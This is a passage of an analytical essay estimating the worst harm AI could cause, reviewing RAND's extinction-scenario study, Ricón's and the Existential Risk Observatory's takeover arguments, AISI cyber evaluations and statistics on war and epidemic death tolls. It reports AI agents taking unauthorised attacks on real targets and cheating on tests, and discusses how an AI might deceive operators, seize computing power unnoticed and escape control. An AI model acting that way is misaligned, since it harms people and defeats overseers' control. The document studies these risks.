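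Even vacuum decay would have a limited reach, because its front could not travel faster than light. On Ord's figures, a front that started on Earth today would never reach a galaxy that is now more than 16.5 billion light years away.

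## Scenario studies of extinction with known technologies

Probes that cross between galaxies and experiments that destroy the vacuum would need machines nobody knows how to build. Some analysts have set these possibilities aside and asked what an AI could do with technologies people already understand. Nobody can dismiss nuclear weapons as fantasy, the way a sceptic can dismiss tiny self-copying machines.

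RAND, an American research organisation best known for its Cold War work on nuclear strategy, published a study of this kind in May 2025. Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon called it *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, described it for general readers in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*

### A hypothesis to refute

Vermeer began as a sceptic who found pandemics and nuclear war more real than AI doom. His team hypothesised that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered. It then tried to disprove this by working out how an AI might exploit nuclear war, disease and climate change. The team ignored whether an AI would want to kill everyone, and did not count a collapse of society unless the whole species died.

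This is close to asking how high the ceiling is, but the hypothesis is hard to test. A single convincing scenario would refute it, but it could still be false if all three scenarios failed, because an AI might use some other method. The word "conclusively" also sets a very high standard. A plan with an even chance of killing everyone would not meet it, so the hypothesis could be true even if humanity were in great danger.

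### Every warhead at once

Nine countries have just over 12,000 nuclear warheads between them. Vermeer thinks that even if an AI could launch them all, the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter would most likely leave survivors. People live too far apart for the explosions to kill them all. If the warheads were spread evenly over the world's land, each would have to cover about 12,000 square kilometres, an area larger than Jamaica. There are also too few warheads to contaminate all the usable farmland. If the AI targeted the places with the most to burn, the fires would still produce less ash than the meteor impact that wiped out the dinosaurs.

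The comparison with the meteor proves little by itself, since a smaller disaster might still kill every human. The other points are more convincing because they directly concern people and their food.

The Lancet Commission on 21st Century Global Threats to Health seems to disagree with RAND. According to Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity*, the commission examined 17 threats and found "extinction potential" in two of them, nuclear conflict and the misuse of AI. It warns that famine after a nuclear war would affect every region, even those far from the fighting. But a famine can reach every region without killing everyone there. Even the worse of the estimates that ÓhÉigeartaigh cites leaves nearly three billion people alive, and the commission would need a further argument that these survivors could later die out. Vermeer says only that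 some people would "probably" survive, so the two views may be closer than they seem.

RAND's finding also applies only to the weapons that exist today. The Debrief reports that Geist, another RAND researcher, told a panel that current weapons could probably not cause extinction. He added that a country could apparently build an arsenal that plausibly would "if it really wanted to". Nielsen doubted a similar claim that Szilard made in 1950. If Geist is right, known physics allows a much higher ceiling on harm than the present stockpile does, though an AI would need a country's industry or cooperation to reach it.

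The Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk* (2026) reports RAND's view that safeguards make it impossible "at present" for an AI to start a nuclear war, but that this could change if governments bring AI into nuclear decisions or if an AI gains unauthorised access. The study also considers an AI that deceives the people who have authority to launch.

### The last five thousand people

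Vermeer thinks a few thousand people could eventually revive the species. If a disaster kills a share m of a population N, the number of survivors is

S = N × (1 − m).

With a population of eight billion, a death rate of 99.99 per cent leaves 800,000 people. To leave only 5,000, a disaster would have to kill about 99.99994 per cent. Percentages this close to 100 are hard to compare, so it helps to count how many times the population would have to halve:

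| Outcome | Share who die | Survivors | Halvings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's threshold for civilisational devastation | 15% | 6.8 billion | 0.2 |
| Famine after nuclear war (grimmer estimate) | about 63% | 3 billion | 1.4 |
| Death of 99 people in every 100 | 99% | 80 million | 6.6 |
| Vermeer's hypothetical disease | 99.99% | 800,000 | 13.3 |
| Close to the smallest population that might recover | 99.99994% | 5,000 | 20.6 |

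By this measure, a famine worse than anything in history would cover only about a fifteenth of the distance to extinction.

The later halvings would probably also be harder, because whoever is still alive is likely to be difficult to reach. Suppose that one disaster kills 99.9 per cent of people and leaves eight million. If a second killed 99.9 per cent of the survivors at random, only 8,000 would remain, which is close to the minimum. But if one person in 100,000 lives somewhere neither disaster can reach, those 80,000 people would survive both, or ten more of the same kind. Someone who wanted to cause extinction would need a different way of finding and killing them.

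On the other hand, survivors' prospects can be worse than their number suggests. If 800,000 people survived at random, a town of 50,000 would have five left. They might never find anyone else and might not know how to grow food. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* quotes the RAND team as accepting that a small surviving population would be far more vulnerable to the next catastrophe. Extinction could follow much later, from a drought or an epidemic that humanity today would easily survive.

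The team also notes that a capable adversary might use several methods together, in which case no single one would have to kill almost everyone. How much this added would depend on whether the methods reached different people, and it would be very little if they all spared the same remote islands.

### Disease and isolation

RAND could not determine whether an engineered pandemic was a likely extinction risk, but could not rule it out. In his article, Vermeer goes slightly further and calls pandemics a plausible extinction threat, because he thinks it is probably possible to design pathogens that kill nearly everyone they infect.

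The main obstacle is infection. The share of people who die is

share infected × share of infected people who die.

A disease that kills everyone who catches it would still leave eight million survivors if one person in a thousand avoided infection. Vermeer expects communities to isolate themselves once they learn of a pandemic that could end the species, so an AI would have to infect them despite their isolation or kill them some other way.

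The AI would have to do this while the people who kept it running were dying or in hiding. The RAND team thinks the infrastructure AI now depends on would almost certainly shut down once enough people had died. An AI that wanted to kill the survivors would therefore need capable robots or human helpers willing to continue.

Being able to start a pandemic is different from being able to cause extinction with one. In RAND's *Is AI an Existential Risk?* (2024), the researcher Jeff Alstott points out that the barriers to biological weapons have historically been information and knowledge. AI could lower those barriers for a person with bad intentions, though according to the Los Angeles Times, humans still oversee and carry out the attack in RAND's pandemic scenario. But knowledge helps much less with spreading a disease to every isolated village. AI could therefore make it much easier to cause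 a pandemic that killed hundreds of millions, while still leaving no one able to cause extinction.

### Heat from the Sun

The RAND team's most surprising result was about climate change. If an AI only accelerated ordinary global warming, some people would survive by moving to cooler places, even to the poles. But industry can also produce gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer says a few hundred million tonnes of these gases, less than the mass of plastic people make each year, would leave nowhere on Earth where people could live.

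Waste heat from industry would have to grow about 10,000-fold to bring the Earth's surface to the boiling point of water. Greenhouse gases can warm the planet with far less effort, because the Sun supplies the heat and the gases only have to trap it. They would also warm the whole planet, so hiding on an island would not help. This is why the greenhouse gas result matters more for the ceiling on harm than the findings on war and disease.

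The team, as quoted in The Sociable, called this "a true extinction threat" and a "potential falsification" of its hypothesis, but added that it was unclear how AI might be instrumental in causing it. That is a reasonable point about whether AI makes the danger worse, but it does not lower the ceiling on harm. If the calculation is right, any government or machine that controlled enough of the chemical industry for long enough could make the Earth uninhabitable.

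The comparison with plastic shows how hard it would be to do this in secret. Industry can produce that much material, but it makes plastic in factories all over the world and employs many thousands of people to do it. An AI would have to hide the purpose of a similar operation from its workers, governments and scientists who monitor the atmosphere. If they discovered the purpose halfway through, they could still close the factories.

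### Four conditions

The RAND team concluded that an AI would fail to cause extinction unless it had all of the following:

1. the objective of causing human extinction;
2. control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or chemical plants;
3. the ability to persuade or deceive people, so that they help it and do not notice what it is doing;
4. the ability to survive and operate without humans to maintain it.

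The objective makes no difference to the ceiling. The team included it because they found that none of their scenarios could happen by accident. For example, a pandemic would leave isolated survivors unless somebody deliberately pursued them, and nobody would secretly produce vast amounts of dangerous gas without a reason. This is good evidence about these scenarios, but it doesn't cover a case MIRI fears, in which an indifferent AI destroys people's surroundings while expanding its own industry.

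Persuasion and physical control are also closely connected. An AI could gain physical control by persuading a factory's owners to let it run the factory, and once it had enough robots, it would need to persuade fewer people. So progress on one of the four conditions could make others easier to meet.

The ability to survive without humans matters most when the AI has to pursue isolated groups, and less when the threat continues by itself. If gases that last for centuries were already in the air, for example, the planet would stay hot even if the AI stopped working. An AI willing to destroy itself might then not need this fourth ability, provided it had released enough gas before its power failed.

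Vermeer considers it plausible that somebody will create an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally. He still opposes halting AI development, because people greatly value its benefits and the catastrophe is highly uncertain. His judgement rests on how likely the catastrophe is and what halting would give up, so someone who thought the worst AI could do is cause extinction could accept it.

### A threat without science fiction

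Many people think arguments about extinction by AI are too fanciful to take seriously. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, told the Associated Press that they are "sci-fi" and appeal to "a certain childish style of thinking".

In Nintil's *Set Sail For Fail?*, José Luis Ricón accepts part of this complaint and examines how much danger remains without science-fiction assumptions. He assumes that nanotechnology can't go beyond what living things already do, and that no scientific discovery will radically empower an AI. He also assumes that the AI can't repeatedly redesign itself to become far more intelligent, and that it is no better at manipulating people than the best human con artist. It does think quickly, remember everything it has read, and plan better than people do. He gives it the goal of making the Earth inhospitable to life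 so that he can examine what it could do without debating its motives.

Ricón compares such an AI to an imaginary version of Google. Real companies waste a lot of effort on holding meetings, replacing employees who leave, and explaining things to colleagues. In his version, everyone shares thoughts instantly, has an excellent memory, and thinks 100 times faster than normal, so a year's thinking would take less than four days. He believes this would be enough to endanger humanity's existence, given enough time.

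This is a much weaker AI than the one MIRI imagines. Its power would depend heavily on where and when it existed. Ricón notes that an AI in the middle of the Amazon jungle could do nothing of interest, and one in seventeenth-century London would be severely constrained. Today it could rent computers, earn money and hire people over the Internet without meeting them.

Ricón thinks the AI would still need either human cooperation or a large number of general-purpose robots for physical work, and he is unsure whether anyone could design great robots without trial and error and on-site experts. He expects the AI to avoid causing a deadly pandemic at first, because it would need people to get physical resources. It could threaten one instead, but a credible threat might reveal its existence. Mass killing would become useful to the AI only after it had a base that could run without people.

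Ricón doubts that persuasion could easily remove this obstacle. Hitler won support partly because many Germans already felt humiliated after the First World War, and Ricón thinks no superhuman orator could have convinced the same country that paper clips were the only thing worth making. An AI might do better by paying people for ordinary work and hiding what the work was for. It wouldn't need extraordinary charm, but it would have to keep the secret for as long as it needed their help.

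Ricón's reviewers thought he underestimated how easily an AI could spread. He had argued that advanced models would be too large to run on most hacked machines, so protecting the biggest data centres would protect most of the computing power that could run them. Carl Shulman replied that an AI could spread its work over many machines more easily than Ricón thought, and could seize computing power in data centres without their owners noticing. Others pointed out that developers can compress models. Ricón conceded that he did not know how far compression could go.

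Ricón's essay is good evidence that an AI could be extremely dangerous without any new science, but weaker evidence that it could cause extinction. His imaginary Google relies on intuition about what a fast, well-coordinated organisation could do, and he does not explain how it would kill the last few thousand people. He recommends simulating an AI takeover in great detail. RAND's study comes close to this, except that it examines how an AI could exterminate people who are still in control.

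### Taking control first

The Existential Risk Observatory thinks RAND chose the wrong problem. Its reply, *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, argues that conquerors seldom win by killing everyone. In 1940 German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, and the Netherlands, a country of some nine million, surrendered. That is one death for every 7,800 people. At the same rate, the world would surrender after about a million deaths, a tiny fraction of the number RAND's scenarios require.

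The Observatory says that once an AI had control, it could bring about extinction "by any means and over any timespan". In a reply to a comment, the argument is that an AI would have billions of years to carry out its plans, but it would need far less time. If the AI allowed each couple only one child, each generation would be about half the size of the one before. Eight billion people would fall to 5,000 after about 21 generations, or some 600 years, without a war or a plague. The isolated survivors who make extinction hard to achieve in RAND's scenarios would not be much of an obstacle, because an AI in control could spend decades looking for them.

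This reasoning is sound if an AI can take control and keep it, but Rotterdam is weak evidence that it could. The German army had already invaded, and the Dutch surrendered because they expected most people to live. People who believed that surrender meant extinction would have much less reason to give up. Controlling one country also didn't make Germany's rule there permanent, since the Allies were still fighting and drove the German army out five years later. In every country, an AI would have to deceive people about its intentions or leave them with no means of resistance.

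The Observatory also objects that RAND considered only three kinds of threat and gave no reason why a future AI should limit itself to them. In its view, the team tried to predict the choices of something vastly more intelligent than itself. Ricón agrees that someone in the tenth century could not have thought of air conditioning, but argues that people today know roughly what the laws of physics are and can foresee the main things an AI would need, such as resources and protection. He may be right about these general needs, but that doesn't mean anyone can list every weapon an AI might use.

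A commenter on the Observatory's reply asked for a concrete example of a better strategy, and another thought the reply changed the subject, since RAND had deliberately studied methods of extinction. Both complaints are fair. The Observatory describes hacking, propaganda and hired helpers in general terms, and admits that the scenario is speculative and that calculations would do little to settle it. RAND's study at least identifies the steps that would have to succeed, so other people can check them.

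But RAND and the Observatory disagree less than the tone of the reply suggests. RAND's conditions for extinction include physical control, persuasion and independence from human maintainers, and an AI that had all three would have much of what it needs to take over. RAND treats these conditions as obstacles, and the Observatory considers what would happen if an AI overcame them.

### What known tools say about the ceiling

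A study confined to known technologies can give only a lower bound on the ceiling, since an AI might discover something worse or build self-replicating machines. ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks further breakthroughs will probably make even more devastating weapons possible. RAND did not establish an upper limit even for known technologies, because it examined only three dangers and left open whether one of them, disease, could cause extinction.

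RAND's climate result is therefore its strongest evidence for a high ceiling. It suggests that an AI could kill everyone without inventing anything if it controlled enough industry and had enough time before anyone intervened. That conclusion doesn't depend on whether tiny machines can work, though it does depend on a calculation that other scientists should check. The obstacles RAND identifies are good reasons to expect a lower ceiling for an AI without such control, at least until it found a way around them.

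The study also leaves out harms whose permanence ranks them above mass death on the ladder. Benjamin Boudreaux, who spoke on the same panel as Geist, worries that AI could slowly weaken the institutions and agency that people need to live meaningful lives. If people stayed alive but lost all say over their future, RAND's study would not count that loss, however long it lasted.

Vermeer recommends reducing the number of nuclear weapons, restricting the most powerful greenhouse gases and improving pandemic surveillance. Each measure would reduce the most harm anyone could do with these technologies, and none requires predicting how an AI would think. They would offer little protection against an AI that had already taken control, because it could rebuild the weapons and switch off the surveillance.

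## Experiments and incidents with current AI systems

RAND asked what would happen if an AI could control weapons, run factories and deceive people. Researchers can test existing systems for simpler versions of these abilities. When a system passes such a test, we know it has at least that ability. A failure is harder to interpret, because the same system might have passed with more time or better tools, and next year's system might pass anyway.

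### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Many people worry that AI could help an amateur make a dangerous virus. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, describe the largest trial so far of whether chatbots give beginners the practical skills this would take. They recruited 153 people with hardly any laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 of them to use the Internet and the best chatbots of the day, with the companies' safety filters switched off. The other 76 had only the Internet. Between June and August 2025, both groups had 39 four-hour sessions to work, without being taught how, on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence.

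Four people with chatbots completed the three central tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with five people without them (6.6 per cent). Hong and colleagues had designed the trial expecting success rates of about 40 and 19 per cent. With so few successes, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so it could easily have missed a real benefit.

In an analysis they had not planned in advance, the researchers pooled all five tasks and estimated that a chatbot makes success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95 per cent interval runs from 0.74 to 2.6, so the chatbots may have lowered people's chances by about a quarter or more than doubled them. People with chatbots got further on average and were ahead at 21 of the 22 stages tracked. But both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because it is easier to learn to handle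 living cells from a video than from written instructions.

The trial also suggests that practical skill is a separate barrier to amateurs making weapons, at least when they have only eight weeks to learn. Everyone in it had plenty of information, one of the barriers Alstott named, yet 94 per cent failed.

However, the trial is weak evidence about the ceiling. It measured what beginners could do alone, whereas an AI with a harmful goal might hire experts or use laboratory robots. The chatbots are also well over a year old, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as an estimate of the worst case. The trial was easier than real life in other ways, because it gave people a fully equipped laboratory and let them practise the tasks separately. Even someone who completed every task would have been very far from causing a pandemic.

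### A network with nobody guarding it

Attacking a computer network takes no manual skill, so an AI system can attempt it by itself. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, has built a simulated company network of about 20 machines to see how far models get in an attack. The attacker starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps to take it over. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert about 20 hours.

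According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16 on average. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then became the second to finish. A few weeks later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gave higher counts for GPT-5.5 and for a newer version of Mythos Preview:

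| Model | Results published | Attempts that completed all 32 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 2 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (newer version) | May 2026 | 6 of 10 |

With only ten attempts, the newer version of Mythos Preview would do this much better by luck nearly one time in five, even if the two versions were equally good. But later models have improved further. The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 get almost all the way through the simulation.

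Small gains in reliability could make much longer operations possible, so an AI that always fails at them today may not be far from succeeding. If an AI gets each step right with probability p, it completes n steps with probability pⁿ. To complete 32 steps 60 per cent of the time, it needs a p of about 98.4 per cent. At that rate, it would complete an operation ten times as long only 0.6 per cent of the time. If p rose to 99.9 per cent, it would complete the longer operation 73 per cent of the time. This model is too pessimistic, because a real system can often retry a failed step.

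The counts in the table may understate what the models can do, because AISI limited how much text each model could process per attempt. AISI expects a higher limit would improve the results. It later ran tests in several fields, including mathematics and software engineering, and found that such limits can make AI agents look less able than they are.

However, the simulated network had no defenders, and the models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concludes only that Mythos Preview is "at least capable" of attacking small, weakly defended networks once it has access to them, and can't say whether it could break into well-defended ones. AISI has also found cheating in all of its tests of cyber ability, which could make some scores too high to treat as lower bounds on what the models can do.

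In May the newer version of Mythos Preview also completed a second simulation, of an industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had completed it before. Industrial control systems run physical machinery, so this result bears more directly on RAND's condition of physical control. But taking over one undefended simulation is much easier than running the world's chemical plants for years undetected.

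AISI also estimates the longest tasks that models can complete 80 per cent of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had revised that to 4.7 months, and the next two leading models did better than either trend predicted. A model that can manage 12-hour tasks, the longest in AISI's collection, would need between seven and eight doublings to reach 2,000-hour tasks, about a year's work for one person. That would take just under three years at the faster rate and about five at the slower one. AISI doesn't offer its trend as a forecast, and task length doesn't measure harm, since an expert can spend a year on something harmless.

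How much harm these abilities could do also depends on how quickly defenders respond. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* finds that the best downloadable models are 4 to 7 months behind the best private ones. People can strip the safeguards from a downloaded model and run it unmonitored. One attempt at the 32-step attack costs about $85 with Opus 4.6 and $46 with GLM-5.2, the best downloadable model AISI had tested. At those prices an attacker could try thousands of networks, and the damage would depend mostly on how many were poorly defended.

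### Agents that acted against real targets

In 2026, AISI disclosed that AI agents had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations during one of its routine cyber tests. In October it published an investigation into why Claude Mythos 5 had pursued a supply-chain attack, one that reaches its targets through software or suppliers they trust. AISI also reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made unauthorised attacks of this kind in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models did.

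The harm from AI so far is tiny by the ladder's standards. Bostrom and Ćirković's financial threshold for a global catastrophe is about 23,000 times Knight Capital's loss.

The small amount of harm so far doesn't show that the ceiling is low. AISI's agents were taking a test, and there is no sign that they were trying to do as much damage as they could. It would be better evidence if a capable system had tried hard to cause a catastrophe and failed, but nobody should run that experiment.

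The incident at AISI weakens one reason for expecting a low ceiling. Narayanan and Kapoor hope to limit an AI's power by giving it no more access than its task requires. AISI tests dangerous abilities professionally, yet its agents reached people and organisations they were not supposed to. Restricting access may still work most of the time, but an estimate of the ceiling should not assume that it always will.

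### Two rejected papers

The argument from nuclear weapons depends on more able agents discovering more powerful technologies, so it matters whether AI systems can do original research. They already do well on tasks that a computer can grade. For example, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, mention agents that beat human experts at optimising small language models. But much research has no score to improve, and a scientist has to decide what to try and what would count as an answer.

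Kirgis and colleagues tested this with the questions behind two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public, so the agents could not look up the answers. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. For each question they had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, and further credit for experiments. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the results.

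They rejected both papers, which scored 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. The agents had done all the engineering themselves, including hundreds of experiments. Nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about this had expected them to get stuck on technical errors. The agents' judgement was much worse than their engineering. They started with sensible ideas, similar to those of the human researchers, but dropped them after small, weak tests. One agent planned to explore for 42 hours and settled on a method after five hours. When AI reviewers criticised their drafts, the agents mostly added caveats instead of trying something else.

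Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. The graders may also have preferred their own approaches. Conference reviews are unreliable too. When two NeurIPS committees judged the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. But these graders had spent months on the same questions, and neither thought the decision was close. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol, the model made nearly all the same mistakes.

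These results count against treating fast thought as equivalent to scientific progress, as MIRI does with its nation of tireless scientists. The agents finished with hours to spare and more than half of their $3,000 unspent, so thinking 10,000 times faster would only have let them write the same poor papers sooner. MIRI can fairly reply that its scientists are brilliant and these agents are not, but then its argument depends on AI acquiring good judgement as well as speed.

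The AI reviewers noticed many of the faults that the human graders later complained about, though they mixed the serious ones with trivial ones. This is some sign that an AI might recognise good research more reliably than it can produce it. If so, developers could use its verdicts to train better AI researchers. But Kirgis and colleagues can't tell whether these reviewers had that ability, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have been right both times.

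The weakness might also matter less for weapons than for AI research. It is usually much easier to tell whether a weapon works than whether a paper is interesting, so an AI might make progress by trial and error. But it would have to run the trials in the physical world, where experiments are slow and people might notice them.

### Fifteen per cent per point

AI systems might soon improve if current ones can help build their successors. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) work out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* when such help would make progress speed up by itself, without more human researchers or computing power. They call this self-sustaining acceleration.

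Their model concerns algorithmic efficiency, which is how little computing power it takes to train a system of a given ability. It has improved enormously. The time needed to train a model to the standard of GPT-2, a system from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Better algorithms affect the pace of further improvement in two ways. They can make the next discovery easier or harder, and they produce more capable AI, which then helps with the research. Progress accelerates by itself if

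s + r × c > 1.

Here s is the direct effect of better algorithms on the pace of improvement, c is their effect on AI capabilities, and r is the effect of AI capabilities on the pace of improvement. Each is an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing when another rises by 1 per cent. Suppose s is 0.4, c is 0.5 and r is 0.8. The total is 0.8, so growth gradually slows. If AI becomes more useful to researchers and r rises to 1.4, the total is 1.1 and growth speeds up.

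An AI that could do all the work of AI researchers would therefore not necessarily cause an explosion in ability. If each discovery makes the next one much harder to find, s is low and the total can stay below 1 even with no humans involved. A shortage of data or of computing power for experiments could also reduce the benefit of more capable AI.

Cunningham and colleagues then use an index of AI capabilities from Epoch AI to estimate how close AI progress is to sustaining its own acceleration. That would require each extra point on the index to make AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. Based on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, they estimate that each point has added about 9 per cent since coding agents appeared. Over ten points, productivity would grow to about 4 times its starting level at 15 per cent per point, and to about 2.4 times at 9 per cent.

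They call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and engineers may misjudge how much AI helps them. The figure also seems to be rising, so AI progress could cross the threshold soon. Even then, systems might improve rapidly at AI research but much more slowly at everything else, including whatever skills are needed to invent a weapon.

AI can still become far more capable below the threshold, because companies keep adding computing power and staff. The result is therefore better evidence about the opposition an AI would face than about how capable it could eventually become. As long as progress depends on resources that people supply, people can withhold those resources, and rival developers are likely to have systems of similar ability. If progress became self-sustaining, one system might pull far ahead of the others before anyone could respond, and could then do much more harm.

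### A danger that experiments can't show

None of these tests could have revealed a danger of extinction. The worst thing a model could do in AISI's simulation was take over 20 imaginary machines. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that each step from there to extinction would need its own evidence.

Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024), in *Extinction Risks from AI*, consider how researchers could test the hypothesis that almost any goal, if an AI pursued it to the extreme, would lead to human extinction. They take no position on whether it is true. Researchers could not test it directly, and even indirect tests usually require building more powerful AI, which would be dangerous if the hypothesis were correct. Researchers would therefore have to study a simplified model of the world.

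They illustrate the difficulty with a rocket. Someone points it at the Moon, and a critic objects that the Moon will have moved by the time it arrives. A model in which the Moon stands still can't settle this, however precise it is, because it leaves out the very thing the critic is worried about. In the same way, a model that could test the usual argument for extinction would need all of these features:

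- It builds the things people care about out of simpler parts. A game with two buttons marked "help" and "harm" would tell us nothing.
- The AI can change or take apart almost anything in it.
- Some outcome in it represents human extinction.
- The AI has some way round the restrictions that people place on it, such as copying itself, manipulating others or doing something its designers didn't foresee.

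Each feature makes the model more complicated. To prove anything rigorously, experts would also have to work out the AI's best strategy. They can do this for simple games, but these lack most of the features on the list. The real world, which has all of them, is far too complicated to solve. Kovarik and colleagues conclude that extinction by AI might be "invisible" to existing scientific methods, whether or not the danger is real.

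This is a good reason not to be reassured by safe results in simple models. But the hypothesis is mainly about what an AI would do with extreme power. Kovarik and colleagues assume that the AI has this power, and say that it may not be achievable in practice. Their paper therefore provides no evidence of a high ceiling, and part of the difficulty they describe doesn't apply to estimating one. For example, finding out whether greenhouse gases could make the Earth uninhabitable doesn't require modelling what the AI values.

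The conclusion also makes some people suspicious, because if no experiment can reveal the danger, no safe result can count against it, and the claim becomes very hard to refute. Defenders of a high ceiling sometimes invite this complaint by citing every new AI success as evidence for their view while dismissing every failure as temporary. If Mythos Preview's completion of the 32-step attack should raise our estimate of what AI could do, then a failure should have lowered it, at least a little.

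Kovarik and colleagues suggest dividing the question into parts simple enough to study separately. This worked for the fear that a nuclear bomb would ignite the atmosphere, which physicists could check without modelling the rest of the world. Several claims behind a high ceiling are also specific enough to be tested and possibly proved wrong. If AI systems with excellent judgement still needed as many experiments as human teams, MIRI's argument that AI could develop weapons rapidly would be much weaker. If robots still could not keep a power station running after decades of effort, an AI could not keep operating long enough to hunt down the last survivors.

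## Disaster statistics and expert forecasts

Nobody can safely test the worst that an AI could do, but there is some indirect evidence. Statisticians have studied how deadly wars and epidemics get, and forecasters have estimated how likely AI is to cause something as bad or worse. Neither group set out to measure a ceiling on harm, so drawing conclusions about one from their results takes some care.

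### A few events do most of the killing

Death tolls vary far more between epidemics than deaths from falling off ladders do from year to year. Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, collected 72 epidemics since 429 BC that each killed more than a thousand people. The median epidemic killed 76,000, but the average was 4.9 million, and the worst accounts for more than a third of all the deaths.

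Statisticians call a distribution like this fat-tailed. In the strict sense that Cirillo and Taleb use, the chance that an event kills at least x people roughly follows a power law when x is large:

P(X ≥ x) ≈ c × x^(−1/ξ),

where c is a constant and ξ measures how fat the tail is. Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, had already estimated ξ for 565 wars and other mass killings since AD 1, and got about 1.6. At that value, wars ten times as deadly are about a quarter as common, so each tenfold step up the scale adds more deaths in total than the step below it. If this went on forever, the average war would kill infinitely many people. The same is true whenever ξ is 1 or more.

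With a tail this fat, the worst disaster so far is a poor guide to the worst one possible. The Second World War killed about 73 million people. If a future war killed more, there would be a nearly two-in-three chance that it killed more than twice as many. Wars that kill at least five million people have come 93 years apart on average, so several decades without one would prove little, and the record of harm from AI is much shorter than 93 years.

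### Stretching the scale

A war can't kill more people than there are, so the true average must be finite. Cirillo and Taleb deal with this by changing the scale on which they measure deaths. Let Y be the number of deaths, scaled up to match today's population, L the smallest number they count and H the population of the world. They define

Z = L − H × ln((H − Y) ÷ (H − L)).

This barely changes small numbers but greatly increases those close to H. With H at 7.2 billion, the population in 2015, a war that killed 100 million people gets a value of 100.7 million. One that killed half of humanity gets 5 billion instead of 3.6 billion, one that killed 99 per cent gets 33 billion, and one that killed everyone gets infinity. Since Z has no upper limit, Cirillo and Taleb can fit the usual formulas for fat tails to it and then convert the results back into real deaths.

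They call the average they get this way the shadow mean. It is higher than the average of the recorded events because it allows for enormous disasters that could have happened but have not:

| Events | Average in the record | Shadow mean | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wars with at least 145,000 deaths (scaled to 2015) | 17.7 million | 36.9 million | 2.08 |
| Epidemics with at least 200,000 deaths | 13.9 million | 20.1 million | 1.45 |

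For wars, the ratio lies between 1.85 and 2.88, depending on how large a war has to be to count.

The finding for wars is the more reliable of the two. Many of the death tolls are little better than guesses, but Cirillo and Taleb repeated the analysis 100,000 times, randomly leaving out up to a tenth of the larger wars each time. ξ stayed well above 1 in over 99 per cent of cases. For epidemics, they estimate ξ at 1.62 with a standard error of 0.52, which gives a 95 per cent range of about 0.6 to 2.6. That range includes values below 1, for which the average would be finite. *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"* (2020) reanalyses the same 72 epidemics and concludes that distributions without fat tails could explain them equally well.

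Neither study can show where the ceiling on harm is, because Cirillo and Taleb chose the ceiling themselves. They set it, as H, at the world's population because a war can't kill more people than exist. No war has come close to that limit. The deadliest relative to population, the wars of China's Three Kingdoms period, killed 19 per cent of humanity. Cirillo and Taleb point out that a tail with a very distant limit looks the same as one with no limit until events get close to the limit. If something always prevented wars from killing more than half of humanity, the historical record would look much as it does now.

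Their fitted curve can still give figures for extinction, though they don't calculate them. It implies that about 1 in 130 of the larger wars would kill at least a tenth of humanity, and that about 1 in 2,900 would leave fewer than 5,000 people alive. Wars of the first size have occurred, but the second figure assumes that the same pattern continues all the way to H, which is doubtful because the last survivors would be so hard to reach.

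No event in either dataset involved an AI. Generals usually stop fighting once they have won, and a virus can't search for people who are hiding from it. An AI might keep fighting after it had won, and it might search for people in hiding. Even for human wars, the past may be misleading, since a war in ancient Italy could not spread to Australia. Cirillo and Taleb think people now have the technology to kill everyone, which would make the historical record too reassuring.

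### A tournament about the end of the world

*Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022. Over four months, 169 people made forecasts and tried to persuade one another. About half were superforecasters, people who had been unusually accurate on short-term questions. The rest were experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and disease.

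The tournament rewarded participants for accurate forecasts and for arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. The organisers could not wait until 2100 to award prizes, so on long-term questions they rewarded participants for predicting other forecasters' answers.

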